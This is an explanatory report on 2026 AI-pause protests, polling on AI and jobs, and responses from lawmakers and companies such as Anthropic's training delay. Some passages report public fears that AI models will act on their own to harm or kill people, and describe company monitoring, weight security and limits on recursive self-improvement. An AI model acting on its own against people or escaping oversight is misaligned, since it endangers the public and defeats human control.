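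Students had also protested about AI on several campuses at once earlier that year. On April 23, 2026, the group Students for Quality Education protested across the California State University system against renewing its contract for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. The system had paid OpenAI nearly $17 million for it, according to The Orion's *CSU wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State* (2026). The protesters objected to the cost, the environmental effects and where OpenAI puts its money.

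That campaign had a more practical target than the October walkouts. The contract was up for renegotiation, and officials at the students' own university could have met the demand by declining to sign it. A student who walked out at SUNY Purchase six months later was asking for something only Congress could provide.

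## The rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters

About two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on October 20. Hundreds had marched against the company in San Francisco in July. KQED appears to have been the only newsroom that covered the October rally. Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable, led the rally and spoke. Max Blair also spoke, for Stop the AI Race, the walkout partner that had organized the July march.

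One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", the complaint behind what Irreplaceable calls "a say". The protesters directed their demand mainly at Congress, but OpenAI could have stopped its own training or promised to stop if its rivals did. Blair's group had been asking for that promise since March. OpenAI is not known to have responded to the rally.

KQED placed OpenAI's headquarters in the Bayview district, almost certainly by mistake. The registration page for a March protest by Stop the AI Race (2026) gives the address as 1455 3rd Street, in Mission Bay. Two people who were at the July march also put the headquarters in Mission Bay: the photographer Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, and the novelist Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. Third Street runs south from Mission Bay into Bayview, which may explain the error.

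### The protest over OpenAI's military contract

Activists had been protesting outside OpenAI's offices since at least May 2024, when KQED found about a dozen people there. Ahead of an international summit in Seoul, they were calling for a pause on the next generation of AI. In February 2025, members of Stop AI, a separate group from Stop the AI Race, chained the headquarters' front doors shut, and police detained them. Police later arrested one member, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises, KQED reported.

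The protest of March 3, 2026, was about war and surveillance. Anthropic had refused to change its contract with the US Department of Defense in ways that, according to Dario Amodei, could have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then signed its own contract for the Pentagon's classified systems. On the evening of March 3, protesters picketed OpenAI with signs reading "QuitGPT", the name of a campaign to boycott its chatbots. They also chalked "No killer robots" on the sidewalk, according to Local News Matters (2026).

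Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a crowd of about three dozen. Most of the people its reporter met used AI regularly, and several were loyal users of Anthropic's Claude. One woman, who worked for a climate nonprofit, was worried about the water and electricity that data centers use. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned the others that AI "will kill everybody". Krueger wanted a broad coalition against AI, but the reporter wondered whether these people had enough in common to form one. By October they were closer to doing so. Krueger's group, Evitable, was one of 22 organizations that had endorsed a single demand, although the walkout brought fewer people to OpenAI's office than the March protest had.

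OpenAI did not respond to Platformer, but it addressed the protesters' concerns publicly, saying that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The day before the protest, it announced that it had added safeguards. One protester told Local News Matters that OpenAI's limits still seemed less strict than Anthropic's. Later that week, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating further changes. The three dozen protesters can't take much credit for the changes, since the first ones came before they gathered. The boycott probably mattered more. It also helped that OpenAI could renegotiate its own contract without waiting for its rivals or a new law.

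### Two Saturday marches

Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march on Saturday, March 21. Organizers planned to start at Anthropic's office at noon, walk to OpenAI's and then xAI's, with speeches at each, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park. They wanted Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each to promise publicly to pause if every other leading company did.

The organizers argued that the companies were already partway to agreeing to a pause. Amodei had said in January that he would "figure something out" if only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in the race. They also cited OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which the company promises to stop competing with a rival that is closer to building AI as capable as people at most work. The charter only weakly supports their argument, because the promise covers only a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes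 safety seriously, and OpenAI would help that rival finish, so nobody would pause. None of the three companies responded publicly to the march, according to Dada.

The usual press figure of nearly 200 marchers is uncertain. It may come from the group's registration page, which lists 189 people as having gone, but some people who register stay home and others come without registering. The local television station KGO reported only "dozens" of people outside Anthropic, the first stop (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). These figures are roughly consistent with a crowd of between 100 and 200.

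The second march was bigger. Stop the AI Race (2026) first announced it for June 27 but held it on Saturday, July 11. Marchers met outside OpenAI, crossed the Fourth Street Bridge and went on to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four days beforehand, the organizer Michaël Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Hunter reported "hundreds", and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds", so attendance probably met or exceeded his forecast. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who described the participants as about half AI safety people and half members of groups such as those opposing data centers.

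The demand was nearly the same as in March, but Trazzi now said explicitly that China would have to stop too. That condition makes the promise safer for a company to give but less likely to take effect.

Anthropic had already come close to making such a commitment. In a passage that Sloan quoted, the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it. The distinction matters because a company that states only an expectation can't be accused of breaking a promise. But a public commitment would not bind Anthropic tightly either. The organizers complained that in February it had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

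At the end of July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, Axios reported. There is no evidence that the march prompted this. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and their views probably influenced him more than the march did.

### The rally at Dreamforce

Stop the AI Race returned on the morning of Thursday, September 17, for what Trazzi called a "rapid-response" march, five days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Because the federal government had not acted on Amodei's and Altman's calls for help, the group appealed to San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city. The planned route ran from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall.

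The march took place on the last day of Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). OpenAI had just postponed its plan to go public. About two dozen protesters turned up, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). No company is known to have replied to the protesters.

The city could have done little for the protesters. San Francisco can regulate what happens within its limits, but companies train frontier models mostly in data centers elsewhere, and they could move their researchers across the bay. They would also have sued and probably won, since cities normally declare emergencies for things like earthquakes and epidemics. The demand makes more sense as a way to force local politicians to take a position.

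### Why the October crowd was smaller

Crowds at the five San Francisco protests rose and fell with the day of the week.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Main organizer | Whom the demand addressed | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Tuesday evening | QuitGPT | OpenAI | About three dozen (Platformer) |
| March 21 | Saturday afternoon | Stop the AI Race | The heads of three AI companies | Nearly 200 (Dada); "dozens" at the first stop (Campbell) |
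| July 11 | Saturday afternoon | Stop the AI Race | The heads of three AI companies | "Hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| September 17 | Thursday morning | Stop the AI Race | The city government | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| October 20 | Tuesday | Irreplaceable | Congress | About two dozen (KQED) |

No one appears to have asked people why they stayed away in October, so any explanation is an inference from this pattern. The simplest is that most people have jobs or classes on a Tuesday. Irreplaceable chose a walkout, which has to happen on a work or school day and is therefore harder to join than a weekend march. The London march in February and the 1982 rally in Central Park were both on Saturdays.

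Short notice may have hurt turnout as much as the weekday did. Stop the AI Race spent weeks preparing the July march but only days on the September one, and the QuitGPT protest was spur-of-the-moment. Irreplaceable's map still showed no site in California four days before the walkout, so some people in San Francisco may have had little time to hear about the rally and invite friends. These five protests can't show which reduced turnout more, because none was a weekday protest with weeks of preparation or a Saturday march called at the last minute.

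The change of organizer explains much less. Stop the AI Race ran the September protest and drew the same two dozen people, in a week when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It was also a partner in the October protest and supplied one of the speakers.

Irreplaceable's focus on campuses could have kept some students away, since a student who walked out of class in Berkeley did not need to cross the bay. This is a guess. No known news report describes a walkout at a Bay Area university that day, so there is no sign of a larger crowd elsewhere.

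The breadth of the October demand may have put off a few people. Sloan joined the July march because its demand was precise and achievable, and would have skipped a march organized around the general idea that AI is bad. But the September protest was as small as the October one, and it also had a specific demand, though one the city could hardly have met.

Attendance may also have fallen less sharply from March to October than it appears. The October figures of two dozen are reporters' estimates, while the 189 for March 21 comes from a registration page, and the reporter who covered that march wrote only of "dozens". Attendance clearly fell from July, when Hunter, who also reported for a local newsroom, saw hundreds.

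Small protests can still make news when participants risk arrest. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on Thursday, November 19, the day the company's shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The news site Mission Local tagged the story "stopai", so the protesters probably included members of Stop AI, the group that had chained OpenAI's doors shut the year before.

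## Public opinion on AI job loss and on stopping AI development

Most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, published on October 8, 2026, twelve days before the walkouts. In the poll, 64% said the pace was too fast, about a quarter said it was right, and 8% said it was too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast".

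The pollsters, who interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, also asked what the government should care about. About 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), reports that slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. These priorities resemble Irreplaceable's, but a person can hold them and still want companies to keep building better models.

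### Slowing AI was more popular than stopping it

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, and asked which of four options came closest to their view of what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The option to stop is close to the October 20 demand, except that it would not make companies wait for a plan to share AI's benefits. No known poll asked about the demand itself.

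Other September polls showed broad support for slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on September 18 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending September 20, with a margin of error of 3 points. In that poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Most respondents had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown, which may have made the idea seem safer to support.

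A pause gets more support when pollsters describe it alone and ask a yes-or-no question. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds agreed with it. The firm published its result two weeks before the sponsors released the full bill, so voters were judging a summary.

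Both results call for some caution, since the institute campaigns against superintelligence and Data for Progress works for progressive causes. But the difference in questions could explain, even without bias, why they found about twice as much support as Quinnipiac. Someone who prefers a slowdown but would accept a stop will say yes to a pause, and will choose "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list. So about 3 in 10 Americans preferred a stop to the other options, and perhaps 6 in 10 would have accepted one. Campaigners can honestly cite either figure if they explain which question people were asked.

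### Questions that mention China or lost breakthroughs

Opponents of a freeze argue that it would give China the lead and delay useful inventions. Several pollsters have mentioned such drawbacks in their questions, and most respondents still favored caution.

In a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The result is more believable because the sponsor had no obvious reason to hope for it. A Harris poll mentioned delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025), and a Fox News poll question to registered voters mentioned China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025).

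| Poll | What people would give up for caution | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Faster AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Faster AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Earlier breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Lange, September 2026 | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

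Support for developing AI quickly seems to rise from about a tenth of respondents to between a fifth and a quarter when the question mentions a rival or a lost benefit. This comparison is rough because the polls come from different firms and years, and some made it harder for people to answer that they were unsure. Caution still led by about 50 points with the wording least favorable to it.

The questions are easier than the choice Congress would face, though. "Careful" development sounds sensible, and respondents give up nothing by supporting it. None of them were asked whether the United States should stop if China keeps going. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) observed that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety.

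Loaded wording can shift poll results further. In a roundup of older surveys, AI Impacts listed one in which 33% wanted to slow AI, 39% to continue at the same pace and 11% to speed up. In another, 75% thought "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation that slows it down. "Unchecked" already suggests danger, and the second question had no option for people content with the current pace. According to a summary by Public Citizen, a walkout partner, a 2024 poll from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a campaign group, found three in four voters skeptical that the country should race ahead "unconstrained by domestic regulations", wording that few people would endorse.

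### What a margin of error covers

A margin of error measures how far a poll's result might differ from the truth because the pollster happened to reach some people rather than others. If a country is evenly divided on a question and a pollster interviews 2,140 people chosen purely at random, the result will fall within 2.1 points of the truth in 95 polls out of 100 (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140) = 0.021).

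AP-NORC gives a larger margin, 2.9 points, mainly because real samples need weighting. If too few young people answer, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, so the result depends more on a few individuals. With that margin, the 2,140 interviews are about as informative as 1,140 perfectly random ones. Probably between 61% and 67% of Americans, therefore, thought AI was moving too fast.

Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. If about 800 of the people AP-NORC interviewed were Republicans, the margin for Republicans was nearly 5 points. In the poll, 54% of them thought AI was moving too fast, but the true share could have been just under half. If a fifth of the sample was under 30, the margin for young adults was more than 6 points.

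The margin of error on a change between two polls is wider than the margin on either poll, because both can be off. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll had a margin of 3 points, so the margin on the change is about 4 points and the rise could be chance. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. That was up from 50% a year earlier, a rise that could also be chance.

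The margin of error does not cover errors from question wording or from who agrees to take part. In May, 71% of American respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 7 points lower, although the warnings and security breaches in between should have pushed it up. YouGov recruits volunteers to an online panel, whereas NORC invites randomly chosen households, which may explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac adjusts its samples for region, gender, age, education, race, party and 2024 vote, according to the method notes in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), but it cannot adjust for the possibility that people who dislike AI are more willing to answer questions about it.

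### Opposition to data centers

Data centers were less popular than AI itself. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on September 14 that, in a national poll of 1,000 people, 65% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 11% supported it. Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%, and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed it by 42% to 25%. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in late September, up from 65% in March, a rise too large to be chance if the March poll was about as precise as the September one.

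These questions are about the neighborhood, but a moratorium would apply to a whole state or country. NHPR's *Poll* (2026) described in June a survey that asked New Hampshire residents both kinds of question. Two-thirds would oppose a data center in their own town, but 45% supported a halt to data center development and 34% opposed one. So roughly a third of the local opponents did not support a halt, perhaps because they would accept data centers somewhere else. About half of Democrats and 41% of Republicans supported the halt.

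By June, a plurality of Americans, though not a majority, also wanted the country to stop building data centers (Draeger, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University polled likely voters in Pennsylvania from August 17 to 21. Six in 10 opposed building AI data centers in the United States, as did 8 in 10 of the youngest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds*, 2026).

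Electric bills account for much of this opposition. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* covered a March poll in which support for a data center fell to 12% if it would raise monthly energy costs by $50. In the same poll, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% chose job loss. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that environmental worry had also grown over the past year.

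People who worry about their electricity bills may settle for cheaper power instead of a moratorium. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats, tested two replies to an argument for data centers. The reply that called for building them while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share beat the argument by 44 points. The reply that called for slowing or stopping their "rampant construction" won by only 4. A company that paid for its own power could therefore win over many of the people climate groups hope to recruit.

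### Fear of losing work

In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, 65% said AI would decrease the number of US jobs, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect (CBS News, 2026). Quinnipiac's March poll found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. When Bentley University and Gallup asked about the next decade, nearly 8 in 10 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 6% expected an increase, Semafor reported.

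People were less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 30% feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). That was well under half the share who expected fewer jobs in general, though it had risen from 21% a year before. Reuters and Ipsos found a similar pattern. In August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", BusinessWorld reported. In June 2026, about half feared that AI could put someone in their own household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

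Polls differ on whether young people are the most worried about losing jobs to AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z, then roughly 18 to 29, was the most pessimistic group. Public Citizen's roundup puts the figure for that group at 81%. Two months later, younger people in the CBS News poll were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. CBS News (2026) suggested this was because they knew AI better. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, and their samples of young people were small enough that chance could explain part of the difference.

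Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly 4 in 10 of all adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found concern rising among young adults, with jobs among the reasons. In the November 2025 Harvard Youth Poll of about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 29, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

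### What had happened to young workers' jobs

Young people had some reason to worry. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI can do many of the tasks in these jobs, which include programming and customer service.

This does not mean that 19% of these young workers were fired, because a company can create such a gap by hiring fewer beginners as older colleagues move up. The researchers did not find a general loss of work, and their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Some of the gap may have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back in 2022 because interest rates were rising, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

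French data fit the idea that AI mainly affects people starting their careers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers seem to have kept their existing staff and hired fewer newcomers.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market was hurting young people in general. AI could still have reduced hiring in the United States, where companies may have adopted it faster, but the Canadian findings are a good reason not to blame AI for every graduate's failed job search.

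The evidence therefore supported the SUNY Purchase senior's fear about entry-level coding jobs better than it supported the public's expectation of fewer jobs overall. That expectation may still turn out to be right, because it was about the future and the researchers measured only what had already happened. But as of 2026, most people who expected AI to destroy jobs had probably not lost one to it.

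### How much AI mattered to voters

Only 16% of voters named AI as a policy priority in September, according to Navigator Research results reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026). That share had more than doubled since December but was far below those for jobs and the cost of living. It probably understates AI's influence a little, since someone who blames data centers for a high electric bill may choose "cost of living". Navigator also found that a majority used AI at least once a day, which means that many people who wanted AI slowed down also used it.

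Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported at the end of September that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But voters with that preference can still choose another candidate because of health care or taxes. Politicians learn more from the issues that voters rank first, and few voters yet ranked AI first.

It was also unclear which party voters trusted more on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% trusted Democrats more and 29% trusted Republicans more. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The results probably differ mainly because AP-NORC's include people who trusted neither party or both equally, while Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it. Of the seven issues in the Quinnipiac poll, AI had the largest share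 of voters with no opinion (16%). Many people had evidently not yet connected their worries about AI with a party.

### Why so few of the worried protested

If Quinnipiac's 30% figure is right, about 80 million American adults would favor stopping AI development. A turnout of 2,500 on October 20, near the top of the plausible range, would be about one in every 32,000 of them.

Most sympathizers stay home even when a protest draws a large crowd. *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), by the Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, examines recruitment for a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against NATO's new missiles. About half a million people attended, making it one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history. Klandermans and Oegema interviewed a small sample of people in one community before and after the event. Of every 100 people, 74 sympathized with the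 protest. The campaign had reached 59 of those sympathizers, 10 of the 59 intended to go, and 4 went.

The AI walkouts probably lost most of their potential supporters at the second step, reaching sympathizers. The Dutch organizers reached four-fifths of their sympathizers through a large peace movement backed by local groups and churches. Irreplaceable was only two months old, so most people who agreed with it had probably never heard of the event.

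People are also more likely to join a protest if someone personally invites them than if they only hear about it. In *Process and Protest* (2005), Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule analyzed a large survey of Americans' political activity and found that being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of doing so. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), Doug McAdam compared people who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters with people who were accepted for the same project but withdrew. The two groups held similar views, but those who went had closer ties to other volunteers. A walkout is far less dangerous than the Mississippi project was, but personal ties have mattered at AI marches too.

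Broad agreement can even reduce turnout at protests. A stricter AI law would protect everyone, including people who didn't march for it, so sympathizers have a reason to leave the marching to others. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues tested this with university students in Hong Kong before a 2016 democracy march (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). They told some students how many of their classmates planned to attend. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves. Marching in Hong Kong carried different risks, but the result suggests that campaigners could reduce turnout by advertising that most Americans already agree with them.

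Some people also doubt that anything will help. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and taking his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

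## How lawmakers and AI companies responded, October to December 2026

No AI company, member of Congress, governor, mayor or White House official appears to have responded publicly to the October 20 walkouts. Many companies and officials discussed controlling or slowing AI over the next six weeks, but they gave other reasons, and several were following plans they had made before the walkouts.

### The midterm elections

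Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, two weeks after the walkouts. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that a backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence on policy had partly defined the election. Opposition to data centers was widespread, but only about one voter in six had named AI as a priority in September, so the issue probably decided few races by itself.

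On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology stocks, fell 5.5%. It fell partly because investors worried that the Democratic victory would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors were also nervous about how AI companies would pay for their expansion and whether it would earn enough, so the drop is a poor measure of how much regulation they expected.

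Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said that AI regulation would be a top priority for the new majority, but Johnson noted that he said this in September, before the walkouts. Regulation could also mean anything from labels on AI-generated videos to a halt in training. No candidate appears to have campaigned on the October 20 demand.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats can hold hearings and question executives under oath, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The election therefore made some AI rules more likely but did not make a freeze much more likely. It also gave Irreplaceable little reason to abandon its plan to wait for the next president.

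### Trump on guardrails

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This was a change of tone from less than two months earlier, when he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On November 19, however, he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

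Trump's two remarks are consistent if he had light rules in mind. A freeze could meet his condition about China only if it applied to both countries, and even then he would presumably call it robust regulation.

### A larger crowd outside OpenAI

Five days before Trump's second remark, Stop the AI Race, one of the walkout partners, had asked for a measure binding both the United States and China. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Saturday, November 14, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news site's version of a report by the news agency AFP. They wanted Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen the following Thursday.

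The organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told the crowd that American and Chinese companies might soon build AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present. A former software engineer in the crowd defended the treaty, arguing that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

The crowd was about six times as large as the October 20 crowd at the same building. It also gathered on a Saturday, like the group's bigger marches in March and July. Its demand was closer to the nuclear freeze than October's, because it would bind both powers and it named one thing to ban.

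The demonstrators did not get the treaty they wanted. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The protest probably did not influence the agenda, since the two governments had already announced a dialogue on AI in September.

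Irreplaceable itself does not appear to have held another national protest by early December. It had set aside 2026 for recruiting and 2027 for building a coalition, so a quiet November would not mean it had given up. Its organizers may have been calling the people who signed up in October, which reporters would have had little reason to cover. Humans in Control, another partner, had planned its day of public presentations on AI risk for the same Saturday as the San Francisco rally.

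### A federal rule aimed at China

The federal action from these weeks that was most likely to slow AI development was aimed at China. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been remotely using Nvidia chips located in other countries. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

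The rule was unrelated to the walkouts, but it weakens the objection that American companies would lose their lead to Chinese developers if they stopped. The longer Chinese developers need to catch up, the longer American companies could stop before losing that lead. Supporters of stricter chip controls generally conclude instead that the United States should use the extra time to move further ahead.

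### Congress and the states

In November, Rep. Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Such a ban would be much narrower than the bill he and Sen. Bernie Sanders published in September. It should attract more votes because it would leave most AI products alone.

Sanders kept to the broader demand. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Despite the headline, the speech had no legal effect, because only a president can formally declare a national emergency. The two sponsors are not necessarily at odds, since a senator demanding a complete pause can make a ban on self-improving AI look moderate, much as the nuclear freeze campaign made it easier for Congress to cut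 the MX missile.

No state or city appears to have passed an AI law or data center moratorium because of the walkouts. The strongest state pressure on OpenAI began before the walkouts, on October 14, when eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The lawsuits could cost OpenAI money and change how it treats young users, but they would not stop it from training a new model.

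### Amodei's second essay

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the general plan of Amodei's September essay into proposals for a law and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Amodei still believed that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think that people could not build it safely. This position clearly rejects the October 20 demand, although nothing suggests that he had the marchers in mind.

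Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That model could not have gone on sale for some time anyway. News coverage conflated some of the company's steps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson both described the delay as a pause in releasing a model.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that the reason was the company's misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had no end date because it depended on improving the classifiers. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one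 frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and it gives people time to find problems in a new model before it helps build its successor.

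Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Much of the extra time was for protecting the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Outside pressure may still have contributed to the delay. According to Nolan, people who work on AI safety, once Anthropic's closest allies, were increasingly critical of the company at the time of the announcement. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. These critics are a more plausible influence than the walkouts, because Anthropic recruits from the same small community. But even their criticism may have come too late to cause the delay, since the training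 run had been due to start in November.

Some readers wondered whether the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the essay asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Johnson reported that outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were also working inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. They could check this better than a commenter could, provided Anthropic lets them see its training schedule.

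Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, at least for six weeks.

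### The law Amodei proposed

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test the models. The government could block a release, and could block a training run or internal use if the danger to the public was unacceptable. A freeze would make companies stop and wait for permission to restart, while the proposed law would let them continue unless an agency objected.

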